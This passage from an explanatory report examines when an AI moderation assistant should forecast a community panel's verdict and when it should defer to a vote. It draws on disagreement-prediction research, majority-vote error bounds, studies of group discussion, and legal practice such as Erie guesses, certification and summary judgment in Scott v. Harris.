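| Accent | 0.420 | 0.420 | 8% | almost 0 |
| Dialect | 0 | 0.420 | 30% | 30% |

The classifier method cannot distinguish the accent post from the dialect post. Direct prediction does, but ranks them in the wrong order. For the same μ, higher expected contestedness means lower variance in t, so the more contested post is the more predictable one.

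Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, found the same pattern in votes among simple computer classifiers. They proved that the majority's error is at most

1 − (1 − 2r)² / (1 − 2d)

where r, which must be below one half, is the average error of a single voter and d is the average disagreement between two voters. For a given r, more disagreement lowers the bound. To apply it to one post and a very large vote, let r be the expected share of members who vote against the assistant's guess and d the expected contestedness. For the accent post, the bound is zero, because r is 0.3 and d is 0.42. For the dialect post, it is 84%, well above the true 30%.

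So the bound is safe but can be very loose. It was still informative when Germain and colleagues tested it on several datasets, using 20 versions of a majority vote for each. Neither disagreement alone nor the average error of a single voter was clearly correlated with the majority's error, but the bound, which combines the two, was almost linearly related to it.

### Learning from two votes per post

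If verdicts are too scarce to train on, an assistant can still recover its uncertainty about t from individual votes, but it needs more than one vote per post. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why with X-rays of injured bones. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 50% chance of needing a cast. Perhaps the scan is ambiguous and doctors would split evenly. Or perhaps the model gives the same prediction for two equally common kinds of scan, one where the patient clearly needs a cast and one where the patient clearly doesn't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, both situations produce equal numbers of "yes" and "no".

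A second, independent opinion on each scan shows whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. If they are clear, the two doctors always agree, but if they are ambiguous, all four combinations of the two answers are equally common.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a way of training a model. The model predicts one person's answer, then sees it and predicts a second person's answer to the same question. Someone who already knows how opinion divides learns nothing from the first answer, so any change in the prediction reveals missing knowledge. In terms of votes to remove a post:

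Var(t) = P(first removes) × [ P(second removes | first removes) − P(first removes) ]

For the slang post, the assistant initially gives removal a 50% chance. After one member votes to remove it, the chance that another will do the same rises to 90.5%. The formula multiplies 0.5 by that increase of 0.405 to give 0.2025, the variance found earlier. For the joke, the prediction stays at 55%, so the variance is zero. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on images that people label differently, and its variance estimates were more accurate than those of several existing methods.

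Two votes per post are enough to estimate the average and variance of t, but not always the exact verdict-prediction error. For a panel of three, q(t) is 3t² − 2t³, so the forecast depends on the averages of t² and t³. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k independent labels per case give good estimates of such averages up to the kth power. For a panel of eleven, the forecast depends on powers up to the eleventh, so estimating it this way would take eleven votes per post, as many as the panel itself would cast. In practice the assistant would have to assume a shape for its belief about t or use an approximation.

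The assistant can also ask a few people about a post before deciding whether to convene a panel. Suppose it consults two members about the slang post. If convening eleven members adds a loss of 0.05, consulting two might add about 0.009. The two agree 90.5% of the time, and the assistant can then follow them with about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If they disagree, it convenes the panel. The expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.05 for convening a panel straight away.

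The same poll would be useless for the joke, because the assistant already knows t and is uncertain only about who will sit on the panel.

In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) hid one annotator's label in datasets of conversations labelled for emotion, then predicted it with and without other annotators' labels. On one dataset, the first additional label reduced the logarithmic loss by 0.583 and the next by 0.221. On another, the reductions were 0.180 and 0.069. A poll's value therefore varies a lot with the material, and much of it comes from the first person asked.

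### When contestedness puts cases in the right order

Contestedness does rank posts correctly under some conditions:

- the panel decides by simple majority between two options;
- every panel has the same odd number of members, chosen at random and voting independently;
- the assistant knows t well.

Suppose the assistant knows t exactly, and let m be the smaller of t and 1 − t. The assistant is wrong when the side with share m wins a majority, which becomes more likely as m rises towards one half. Contestedness is 2m(1 − m), which also rises with m, so ranking posts by contestedness gives the same order as ranking them by the assistant's chance of error.

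Small uncertainty about t does little harm if it is roughly the same for every post. The error and expected contestedness then both depend mainly on how close μ is to one half.

Even then, the community has to set the threshold using the verdict-prediction error. With a convening cost of 0.05 and a panel of eleven, the assistant should defer if between 27% and 73% of members favour removal, which means a contestedness above 0.40. With a panel of 101 at the same cost, the range narrows to 42% to 58%, and the threshold rises to 0.49. If some posts go to small panels and others to large votes, contestedness can even rank posts in the wrong order. The joke is more contested than the accent post, but the verdict of a 1,001-member vote on the joke is far more predictable than that of an eleven-member panel on the accent post.

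Random selection matters as well. Suppose the community consists of two equal groups, one that would always remove a certain kind of post and one that would always keep it. Contestedness is 0.5, and a randomly chosen panel is equally likely to remove the post or keep it. But if the rules reserve six seats for the first group and five for the second, the panel will remove the post every time.

The hardest condition to meet is probably that the assistant knows t. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that t is 0.95 and a 10% chance that it has misread the post and t is 0.05. Its error is about 10%, compared with 8% for the accent post, even though contestedness is only 0.095, compared with 0.42. A modest chance of misreading a post can therefore give the less contested post the higher error, and an assistant is most likely to misread posts that are unlike anything it has seen.

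### Division as a reason of its own

A community may still want contested posts to go to a vote for reasons unrelated to error. If 55% of members would remove the joke, the other 45% may accept losing a vote more readily than a forecast that they would have lost. A divided public may also deserve a hearing even when the result is known. Peter's account of legitimacy, which values participation for its own sake, supports this view.

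The loss can include this reason as a separate term. Let w be the loss from deciding a post without a vote, per unit of contestedness. Then:

defer when verdict-prediction error + w · E[2t(1 − t)] > c

With a convening cost of 0.05, a vote on the joke by 1,001 voters is worthwhile if w is at least about 0.1, even though the assistant can already predict the result. A vote on the slang post is worthwhile at any w because the assistant's error is 50%. Raghu and colleagues' direct method suits the new term well because it estimates expected contestedness without adding the assistant's own ignorance.

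Someone has to choose w, like the convening cost, and it can't be inferred from past verdicts. Contestedness is also a crude measure of who deserves a hearing. If the slang word is an insult aimed at a group that makes up 5% of the community, and only that group wants the post removed, contestedness is 0.095, the same as if 5% of members disliked a post's spelling.

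## How well can disagreement be predicted, and does it track verdicts?

Even where ranking posts by contestedness would work, an assistant has to predict contestedness from the post itself, before anybody votes. Researchers have tried this kind of prediction with eye scans, abusive posts and recorded conversations. Nearly all of them scored their predictions against how much individual opinions varied. Only the oldest experiment also used the decision of a group that had discussed the case.

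### Doctors alone and doctors together

Raghu and colleagues studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. Doctors grade each photograph from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form), and a patient graded 3 or higher needs to see a specialist promptly. Most photographs had one to three grades, each from a doctor working alone. The doctors disagreed on more than 20% of the photographs about whether the patient needed a specialist.

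In the first test, the models had to tell photographs with high disagreement from the rest. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen high-disagreement photograph above a randomly chosen low-disagreement one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. The best model trained directly on disagreement reached 78.1%, and the best one that first predicted the spread of grades reached 76.6%.

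The second test used a group's verdict instead of division among individuals. For a smaller set of photographs, three doctors graded each one alone, then discussed it and agreed on a single grade. Each photograph also had many individual grades, usually more than ten and mostly from specialists. Raghu and colleagues tested whether the models' disagreement scores could identify the photographs on which the group's grade differed from the most common individual grade, even though the models had never trained on a group's grade. The AUC was 81.0% for the best direct model and 79.0% for the best alternative. On the simpler question of whether the patient needed a specialist, the figures were 86.2% and 85.5%.

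This is the best evidence that predicted disagreement can stand in for uncertainty about a verdict. When doctors working alone disagree about a photograph, a group is more likely to overrule most of them. Jung and colleagues' system for judging chatbot answers also tended to decline the cases that divided people most, but those people voted separately and never made a joint decision.

A disagreement score doesn't predict the group's grade, however. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs, one that every doctor graded 1 and one with widely spread grades. After discussion, the group gave both a 1. A system that sent divided cases to a group would have convened three doctors for the second photograph. That would have been unnecessary if the system could have predicted the 1, but the spread of grades doesn't show whether it could.

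The second test also measured when the doctors' majority would be wrong about the group's grade, but a deferral rule depends on the chance that the AI will be wrong about it. Doctors working alone tend to grade too low. An AI that had learned this could predict a 2 where most doctors had given a 1, and so match the group's grade on some photographs where the majority was wrong.

Another drawback of AUC is that it measures only the order of the scores, so it could be 81% whether groups departed from the majority on 2% of photographs or on 30%. With a convening cost of 0.05, an AI that follows the majority by default should call a group rarely at 2% but often at 30%.

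Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by how far individual grades lay, on average, from the group's grade. The best model's scores and a ranking based on five doctors' grades matched this ranking about equally well, each with a rank correlation of about 0.68 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The comparison gave the doctors an advantage, because their ranking used the distance between their grades and the group's, which nobody would know before the group met, whereas the model used only the photograph.

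A retina is either diseased or healthy, so the doctors' group grade is evidence of a fact, and discussion can reveal signs that some of them missed. A panel judging a sarcastic joke may have no such fact to discover.

### Predicting division from a post's text

Later experiments on posts all tried to predict division among individuals. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, took three collections of posts that online workers had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity on three- or five-point scales. They trained small networks to predict the variance of the ratings from the text alone. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from about 0.3 to 0.45. On average, the networks predicted higher variance for more divisive posts, but they were poor at distinguishing moderate from extreme division.

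Zhang and Çöltekin also defined an index for posts that split raters into opposing camps:

opposition = 2 · min(L, H) · (1 − M)

L, M and H are the shares of raters who chose low, middle and high ratings. The index is 1 if half the raters chose each end of the scale, and 0 if at least one end got no ratings. For posts with an actual index close to 1, the networks predicted only about 0.4.

Part of this gap probably comes from having few raters per post. Suppose four people rate each post, always choosing one end of the scale, and there are ten posts that divide the public 80 to 20 for every post that divides it evenly. A 2–2 split occurs on 37.5% of the evenly divided posts and 15.4% of the others, so about 80% of all 2–2 splits come from the 80–20 posts. Even a forecaster who knew the public's true division on every post would give the 2–2 posts an average index of only about 0.52. Zhang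 and Çöltekin mention noisy ratings as a possible cause, along with the rarity of extreme cases and differences between raters that can't be inferred from the text.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested how well models of five sizes predict disagreement about hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. Some of the models had extra reinforcement training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items where at least a third of annotators rejected the majority label, these models came closer to the actual split among annotators than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons. A sample of their reasoning usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved the forecast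 in 70% of comparisons.

Human labels were often more useful than a bigger model. On hate speech, a small model trained on thousands of labels reached a correlation of 0.55 with the actual variance in human labels, while the best language model reached 0.46. On chatbot preferences, the small model reached only 0.02 and the best language model 0.23. These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, but extra size helped less with predicting disagreement than with predicting the majority label. Larger models tended to predict the majority label better in 26 of 30 settings, but they tended to match the split on the most divided items better in only 17.

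The study's most useful result for a panel comes from comparing two ways of questioning a model. One method asked the model what share of annotators would choose a label, and the other asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the share tracked the variance of human votes better in 95% of comparisons, but it predicted the majority label better in only 28%. A developer who tuned an assistant to predict disagreement would therefore have chosen the method that was usually worse at predicting the majority label.

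### Comparing reasons as well as votes

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, prompted a single language model to act as five moderators with different priorities, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following the law. Each moderator voted to keep or remove a post and explained its vote. A separate program measured how similar the explanations were. The paper sorted the posts into four groups by whether at least four moderators agreed and whether their explanations were similar.

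The test used 1,000 posts from a collection that keeps every annotator's rating, and it measured human disagreement by the spread of those ratings. The agents' pattern of votes and reasons had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, which accounts for about 17% of the variation, and an AUC of 0.72 for finding the most disputed quarter of posts. Using only how evenly the agents' votes split gave a correlation of 0.34 and an AUC of 0.66. A model trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement did slightly better than either, at 0.43 and 0.73.

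| Agents' votes | Agents' reasons | Number of posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a moderator who reviewed every split would read most of the posts. People disagreed most about the 127 posts on which the agents gave similar reasons but voted differently. Wawer and Chudziak recommend these for human review, reasoning that the agents understand the post the same way but weigh its features differently. They would leave posts to the AI when the agents agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed more about those than about posts on which the agents agreed for different reasons. The latter group had only 41 posts, so this difference may be due to chance.

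One of the 127 posts complains that "these people" are destroying everything the writer's side has built. Two of the agents voted to remove it because it attacks a group, and two voted to keep it because it is political speech. They may have disagreed about values, or they may have imagined different groups, since the post doesn't say who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't tell which explanation is right. The difference matters for a panel because its members could look up the rest of the conversation, which might show who was meant.

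### Learning from votes on a related case

Text explains only part of how people divide, so an assistant may also want to use votes already cast. Wen and colleagues, who measured how much one annotator's label helps predict another's, also used votes on one line of a conversation to forecast how three annotators would label the next. This resembles an assistant using one panel's votes to forecast the next panel's decision on a related post.

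Their results suggest that a community should record how its panels voted as well as who won. On one dataset, when the forecast used the full count, adding the third annotator's vote on the current line raised the typical probability it gave to the actual votes on the next line by about 32%. When the forecast used only the majority label, adding the third vote lowered that probability by about 16%. This is probably because a tie between two votes still shows disagreement, while a 2–1 majority among three gets the same label as a unanimous vote. A second dataset showed the same pattern with smaller effects. On a third, the gain from the full count was too small to distinguish from zero.

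Wen and colleagues also tested whether extra votes help more on some lines than on others. On two of the datasets, choosing which lines got the extra votes worked better than spreading them evenly, but on the third it did not. They predicted the complete vote count, from which one could work out a majority. But the annotators voted separately, so the target was still a set of individual opinions.

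### What discussion can settle

Panels usually talk before they vote. If discussion changes minds, an assistant that perfectly predicts members' initial opinions may still predict the verdict poorly.

Discussion can change many people's minds when a question has a right answer. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which online workers argue over several turns about each other's answers. In a difficult word-association task, the system raised individual accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The workers would have looked divided before the discussion, when a third of the answers were wrong, but nearly everyone gave the same answer afterwards.

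Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, examined which disputes end this way. They recruited 316 online workers in the United States for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, using a written definition. The experiment then ran as follows:

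1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone and predicted how far others would agree.
2. The system formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two.
3. The group discussed the text in two rounds of typed chat.
4. Each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

A dispute counted as resolved only if every member ended with the same label. The analysis covered 308 groups, including 102 in which one member had dropped out, leaving one person on each side.

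Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if their members attributed it to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. The odds of resolving a case were about 88% lower if every member called it subjective than if nobody did, and about 77% lower for vague definitions and contradictory evidence. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, and may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. The figures therefore don't show that an assistant could use subjectivity to predict which disputes will last.

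The initial majority was a poor predictor of where a group of three would end up, since groups reached the majority's label only about half the time. The other outcomes included adopting the dissenter's label and failing to agree. A panel that votes may well side with the initial majority more often than that, because it still returns a verdict when its members fail to agree, and the initial majority could win that vote.

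On the task with a written definition, discussion made individual workers more accurate. Smaller groups of workers who reconsidered their answers without discussion showed no detectable improvement, whether or not they saw how others had voted. Exchanging arguments seems to have helped more than learning that others disagreed.

Groups were also more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. In those groups, the agreed label was more likely to be correct on cases with a known answer. An assistant can't tell from a post whether one member will write much more, because that depends on who is on the panel.

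The workers themselves weren't good at predicting disagreement. On the task with a written definition, their predictions had a balanced accuracy of 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. On sarcasm, they did no better than guessing. A community that asked its members to flag posts likely to divide people would probably miss many of those posts.

### Missing facts and unclear rules

People can disagree about a post because they lack a fact, because the rule is vague or because they want different things. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to distinguish some of these causes before choosing a remedy. Online workers rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity, giving a range of ratings they would accept instead of a single score. Wide ranges showed that individuals were unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Ranges that overlapped less than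 expected by chance showed disagreement between people.

They tested two remedies on new workers. One added context, such as the comment a Wikipedia editor was replying to. The other added guidelines that small groups had written after discussing their disagreements. One guideline was that criticism of a policy rather than a person isn't toxic.

Each remedy reduced the problem it was meant for. Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% in the most ambiguous tenth of word pairs and by 25.7% in that of comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% in the most disputed tenth of word pairs and by 11.2% in that of comments. Each tenth contained only five items, and extreme scores tend to fall when new people rate the same items. But the other remedy produced no significant fall on the same items, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the results.

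Guidelines made no significant difference when workers applied them to every item. Context reduced average ambiguity in both tasks, but average disagreement about the comments rose by 3.5%, which did not meet Chen and Zhang's threshold for significance. They suggest that context may have brought out new differences over what counts as toxic. If so, a panel that learns the background to a post may be more divided than people who read the post alone, and an assistant trained on those readers' judgments would underestimate the panel's division.

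Why members disagree affects whether a panel is worth convening. Suppose 100 reported posts each divide members evenly on first reading. On 40 of them, members split only because they haven't seen the conversation around the post, and everyone who reads it agrees. If the assistant can read the conversation too, it can predict those 40 verdicts almost perfectly. A rule that sends every post that divides members on first reading to a panel would still convene all 40 panels, for a total loss of 2 if each panel counts as a loss of 0.05. If the assistant can't see the conversation, it has about a 50% chance of being wrong on each of those posts, and the same 40 panels are well worth convening.

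When members disagree because a rule is unclear, predictions of disagreement can become outdated. Once the community decides whether its rule covers criticism of a policy, for example, members may stop disagreeing about such posts. An assistant trained on older votes would keep predicting disagreement until it had seen enough new votes.

### Annotators and members

A prediction of disagreement also depends on whose disagreement the training data record. The workers in Schaekermann and colleagues' study all lived in the United States; 58% were aged 35 or under and 6% were over 55. The study of language models' reasoning assumes only that the people who labelled each item represent the wider pool of annotators, which may not resemble the members of any community. Wawer and Chudziak themselves chose the five priorities in their prompts, and giving all five agents the same prompt removed the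 advantage of comparing the agents' reasons. They also cite research that found substantial disagreement about safety between experts and a diverse crowd. In the retinal study, the specialists who graded the smaller set agreed with each other more than the doctors who graded the main set did.

Annotators and community members can have similar levels of contestedness but reach different verdicts. Suppose 60% of annotators would remove a type of post, but only 45% of the community's members would. Contestedness is 0.48 among annotators and 0.495 among members, so a disagreement predictor trained on the annotators would look almost perfectly accurate. But a panel of eleven annotators would remove the post 75% of the time, while a panel of eleven members would remove it only 37% of the time. An assistant that relied on the annotators would remove the post and expect to be wrong 25% of the time,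 but it would be wrong 63% of the time.

Training on votes from the community's own members would avoid this error, but it wouldn't show what those members decide after discussion. The three doctors came closest to a panel, but their grade was a diagnosis with no authority over a community. To test whether predicted division tracks a binding verdict, researchers would need members' opinions from before the discussion and the panel's verdict on the same cases.

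The 2021 NeurIPS experiment collected something similar, since it has reviewers' assessments and two committees' decisions for each paper.

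## How do courts and communities decide which cases need a collective verdict?

Courts have long had to choose which questions to send to a jury or another court, often when the verdict itself is the only standard for a correct answer. Some judges predict the verdict and ask for a real one only when they are unsure of their prediction. Others look for signs that people would disagree. Communities such as Wikipedia often let a decision stand unless somebody objects.

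### Forecasting another court's ruling

US federal courts often have to apply state law, for example when people from different states sue each other. Before 1938 they could disregard a state's judge-made law and apply general principles of their own. Shaull (2020), in *An Erie Silence*, describes a Kentucky taxi company that took advantage of this. It wanted a monopoly at a railway station, which Kentucky's highest court considered illegal, so it reincorporated in Tennessee, went to federal court and won. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. Federal courts must now accept what a state's highest court says the state's law is, even if that court has misread it, as Hart would say it can.

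If a state's highest court has never ruled on a question of state law, federal judges usually predict how it would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess". In one of Shaull's examples, a couple crashed into a trailer that a truck driver had overturned, and they sued the trucking company for choosing its driver carelessly. Minnesota's highest court had never decided whether to allow such claims. The federal judge predicted that it would allow them, so the judge let the case go ahead.

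The judge could instead have used certification, in which a federal court sends a question of state law to the state's highest court and applies the answer. State courts generally accept a question only if the answer could decide the case and none of their precedents settles the question.

Federal judges can certify a question of state law, which means asking the state's highest court to answer it. *Certification Comes of Age* (2025) quotes a Supreme Court opinion that says certification saves time and resources in the long run but leaves its use to the judge's discretion. The Court thought it particularly suitable in a case where federal judges in New York had to predict Florida law, because the question was new, Florida's law was unsettled and Florida was a distant state, all of which make a prediction less reliable.

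Shaull lists the factors that one federal court in Iowa considers:

- how unsettled the question is;
- whether the available legal materials would help to answer it;
- how well the federal court knows the state's law;
- how busy both courts are;
- how often the question is likely to come up again;
- how old the case is, and whether a delay would harm the parties.

Most of these fit the deferral rule for verdicts that are themselves the standard. Unsettled law, thin materials and unfamiliarity raise the verdict-prediction error, while busy courts and harmful delays raise the convening cost. But the rule considers one case at a time, so it leaves out how often a question will recur. Suppose one verdict would settle k similar cases, and the AI would otherwise make the same forecast in all of them. If the forecast has a chance e of being wrong and a verdict costs c, the AI should ask when

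k · e > c

With e at 0.02 and c at 0.05, a verdict isn't worth seeking for a single case, but it is for three.

The other court may also refuse to answer. Shaull reports that seven of the ten largest states don't accept questions from federal trial courts. In Tennessee, a federal trial court asked the state's highest court whether the state's cap on punitive damages was constitutional, and the state court declined to answer after seven months. A federal appeals court then predicted that the cap was invalid, but the state court later indicated that it would have upheld it. Tennessee's own courts kept applying the cap, so the amount a person could win depended on whether a state or federal court heard the case.

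Some critics want federal courts to stop forecasting how a state's highest court would rule. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts' "Erie Guessing"* (2025) announced a brief in a case involving Uber, in which the advocacy group argued that federal judges should apply what that court has declared, not what they imagine it would say. Shaull describes a similar proposal, under which federal courts would apply state law as it stands and never extend it. This avoids forecasting, but it could keep an old rule in use after the state's own courts were ready to abandon it. It also fits the online community's borderline posts poorly, because there may be no existing ruling to apply.

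### How often the forecasts are wrong

*Examining the Power of Federal Courts to Certify Questions of State Law* (2003) notes that state courts have often "corrected" federal rulings on their law. *Erie & the Eighth Circuit* (2010) gives examples from Missouri and Kansas. To find out how often this happens, Shaull looked for later state responses to 100 forecasts of state law by federal courts in the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota. State courts had approved 23 of the forecasts, the states had rejected 5, and the relevant state's highest court had never cited the other 72.

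The states rejected 18% of the 28 forecasts that drew a response. The error rate across all forecasts could be anywhere from 5%, if every forecast that drew no response was right, to 77%, if all of those were wrong. With a convening cost of 0.05, asking the state court about a typical question would be justified at an error rate of 18% but would only break even at 5%.

Shaull interprets the state courts' silence mostly as acquiescence and concludes that federal courts should keep forecasting. At least 39 of the 72 uncited forecasts were 15 or more years old, so those courts had time to respond. But a state court can only decide cases that people bring to it. It may never have had a suitable case, or the parties may have settled.

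The counts have other problems. Shaull counted approvals by lower state courts, which can be wrong about what the highest court would do, and one of the five rejections came from a legislature. All five rejected forecasts came from the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals, but state courts also approved more than 30% of that court's forecasts, a higher share than in the whole sample. State judges may pay more attention to an appeals court than to a trial court.

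A forecast can also influence the ruling it was meant to predict. In 2003 Minnesota's highest court adopted a federal trial court's account of what a plaintiff must prove in a suit over the publication of private facts. The federal judge may have predicted what the state court already thought, or may have persuaded it. If panel members saw an AI assistant's forecast before they voted, it would be similarly unclear whether the assistant had predicted their verdict or influenced it.

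### Would other judges find it obvious?

The European Union gives national courts less freedom to forecast. A national court whose decisions nobody can appeal generally has to refer questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice allowed exceptions for questions that are irrelevant to the case, questions it has already answered, and questions whose answer is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

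Under the last exception, the national court's judges must be convinced that the answer would be as obvious to courts in the other member states and to the Court of Justice as it is to them. An AI assistant could follow a similar rule and decide a post itself only if it predicted that other competent judges would all confidently reach the same answer.

The test is hard to apply because judges who are sure of an answer must also estimate how sure everyone else would be. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court of Justice kept the test but tied it more closely to evidence. A national court that declines to refer a question must explain why. It doesn't have to compare every language version of an EU law, but it must consider the differences it knows about. It must also be especially careful if courts have already interpreted the law in conflicting ways.

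The US Supreme Court relies heavily on conflicts between lower courts to choose its cases. It hears a few dozen of the several thousand cases that people ask it to review each year. Its Rule 10 lists reasons for taking a case, including conflicts between federal appeals courts or between state high courts over the same point of law, and important questions that the Court has not yet settled. The Court rarely takes a case just because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule, so a mistaken ruling that affects only one person usually stands.

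When two appeals courts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them has predicted the Supreme Court wrongly, whichever answer the Supreme Court would give. So if two courts disagree on a share d of such questions, their average error rate is at least d/2. For example, if they disagree on 20% of the questions, at least one court is wrong on 10% or more of them.

The same calculation works for two AI assistants that forecast a panel's verdict, and it doesn't require knowing any verdicts. It gives only a minimum for their errors, because two assistants trained on the same data could agree on every post and make the same mistakes. It also doesn't measure disagreement among the panel's members, since two assistants can agree about the likely verdict on a post that divides the panel.

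### What a reasonable jury could find

A judge in a US civil case can grant summary judgment, which decides the case without a jury, only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. In deciding this, the judge must interpret the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial. The test is whether reasonable people could disagree, so a judge who expects the jury to side with the defendant must still hold the trial if a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff.

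*Scott v. Harris* (2007) shows how badly judges can misjudge which cases need a collective verdict. In 2001, police near Atlanta clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He refused to stop, and they chased him for about nine miles. Officer Timothy Scott then rammed Harris's car, causing a crash that left Harris paralysed. Harris sued, claiming Scott had used unreasonable force. Two lower courts refused to grant Scott summary judgment.

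The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by eight votes to one after watching video from the police cars. The majority wrote that Harris's account of his driving was so discredited that no reasonable jury could have believed it. The dissenter, Justice Stevens, had watched the same video and thought it supported the lower courts. The majority put the video on the Court's website so readers could judge for themselves.

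### Showing the chase to 1,350 people

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, accepted the invitation on the public's behalf. They ran their study as follows:

1. They drew about 1,350 people at random from a panel of 40,000 American adults who answer online surveys.
2. Each person read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including Harris's injuries, with instructions to think as a juror would.
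3. Each person watched about six minutes of video, edited from the recordings of two police cars.
4. They rated how dangerous Harris's driving was, whether the chase was worth the risk, who was more at fault, and whether the danger justified ending the chase in a way that put Harris's life at risk.

Kahan and colleagues also recorded people's backgrounds, politics and cultural outlook. One scale separated "hierarchs", who favour clear lines of authority, from egalitarians. The other separated individualists from communitarians, who think society should look after its members' needs.

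Most people agreed with the Court. About 75% thought the force was justified, although 15% agreed only slightly, and about 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police. The chase itself was more controversial, with 45% saying it wasn't worth the danger to the public.

The next table gives the average answers of several groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Groups compared | Harris put the public at great risk of death | Chase not worth the danger | Force justified |
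|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | 4.42 / 5.03 | 3.87 / 3.04 | 3.51 / 4.55 |
| Democrats / Republicans | 4.85 / 5.14 | 3.55 / 2.70 | 4.07 / 4.82 |
| Liberals / conservatives | 4.74 / 5.15 | 3.45 / 2.87 | 4.01 / 4.80 |
| Egalitarians / hierarchs | 4.90 / 5.05 | 3.52 / 2.84 | 4.14 / 4.73 |
| Communitarians / individualists | 4.94 / 5.02 | 3.38 / 2.96 | 4.23 / 4.65 |
| Income under $35,000 / $50,000 or more | 4.66 / 5.15 | 3.35 / 3.09 | 4.25 / 4.54 |
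| University degree / high school or less | 4.89 / 5.02 | 3.33 / 3.17 | 4.10 / 4.61 |
| Northeast / South or West | 4.78 / 5.02 | 3.37 / 3.04 | 4.20 / 4.58 |
| Women / men | 4.92 / 5.04 | 3.25 / 3.09 | 4.37 / 4.52 |

The difference between women and men on the use of force could easily be due to chance. City dwellers and others gave nearly the same answers. Older people in the study saw about as much danger as younger ones, although Stevens had suggested that his younger colleagues overestimated the danger because they hadn't learned to drive on two-lane roads.

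No group in the table clearly opposed the use of force on average. Black respondents came closest, at almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, but they made up only 6% of the sample, or about 80 people. To find sharper divisions, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the answers of people who combined several of these characteristics. They described four imaginary jurors:

- Ron is a rich, conservative white man from Arizona, with strongly hierarchical and individualist views.
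- Pat is average in every respect.
- Bernie is a white, left-wing professor from the Northeast, with very egalitarian views.
- Linda is a liberal Black woman from the Northeast, with a modest income and strongly egalitarian and communitarian views.

| Share predicted to agree | Ron | Pat | Bernie | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
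| Chase not worth the danger | 24% | 45% | 73% | 77% |
| Harris more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |
| Force justified | 87% | 78% | 42% | 35% |

These percentages are estimates for extreme combinations of characteristics, and few people in the sample would have matched Linda or Ron closely. All the recorded characteristics together explained only about 4% to 14% of the variation in opinion, depending on the question, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar recorded characteristics. But the study showed that many of the people the Court had called unreasonable had something in common.

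### A predictable verdict and a wrongly cancelled trial

The survey can't show how a real jury would have decided because, as Kahan and colleagues point out, jurors would have seen other evidence, heard lawyers' arguments and talked to each other. One can still use the 75% figure to compare the Court's test with the deferral rule.

If eleven randomly chosen people voted on the case by simple majority, without discussion, they would side with the officer about 97% of the time. An AI that knew this would have a verdict-prediction error of about 3%, which is below a convening cost of 0.05, so it should decide the case itself. But a random jury of twelve would have about a 97% chance of including at least one person who initially thought the force unjustified. Federal civil juries normally have to be unanimous, so either the others would have to persuade that person or that person would have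 to persuade them.

The verdict also depends on who is on the panel. Eleven people like Linda would find the force unjustified about 85% of the time, while eleven people like Ron would almost always find it justified. The Court was probably right about what most Americans would think, but it needed to show that no reasonable person would disagree.

Kahan and colleagues advise a judge who is about to grant summary judgment to picture the people who would see the facts differently. If the judge can imagine only scattered individuals, the judge can end the case without a trial, because a few potential jurors would almost always disagree. If the judge can picture a group with a shared identity and experience, the judge should consider whether ending the case would signal to that group that its view doesn't count.

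The number of people who would disagree doesn't distinguish these situations, so a judge applying Kahan and colleagues' test must also predict who they would be. The test also assumes that judges can overcome a common bias. People notice how values influence what others see but tend to miss the same influence on themselves. Stevens's dissent gave the other eight justices an unusually clear warning, yet they still declared that no reasonable jury could disagree with them.

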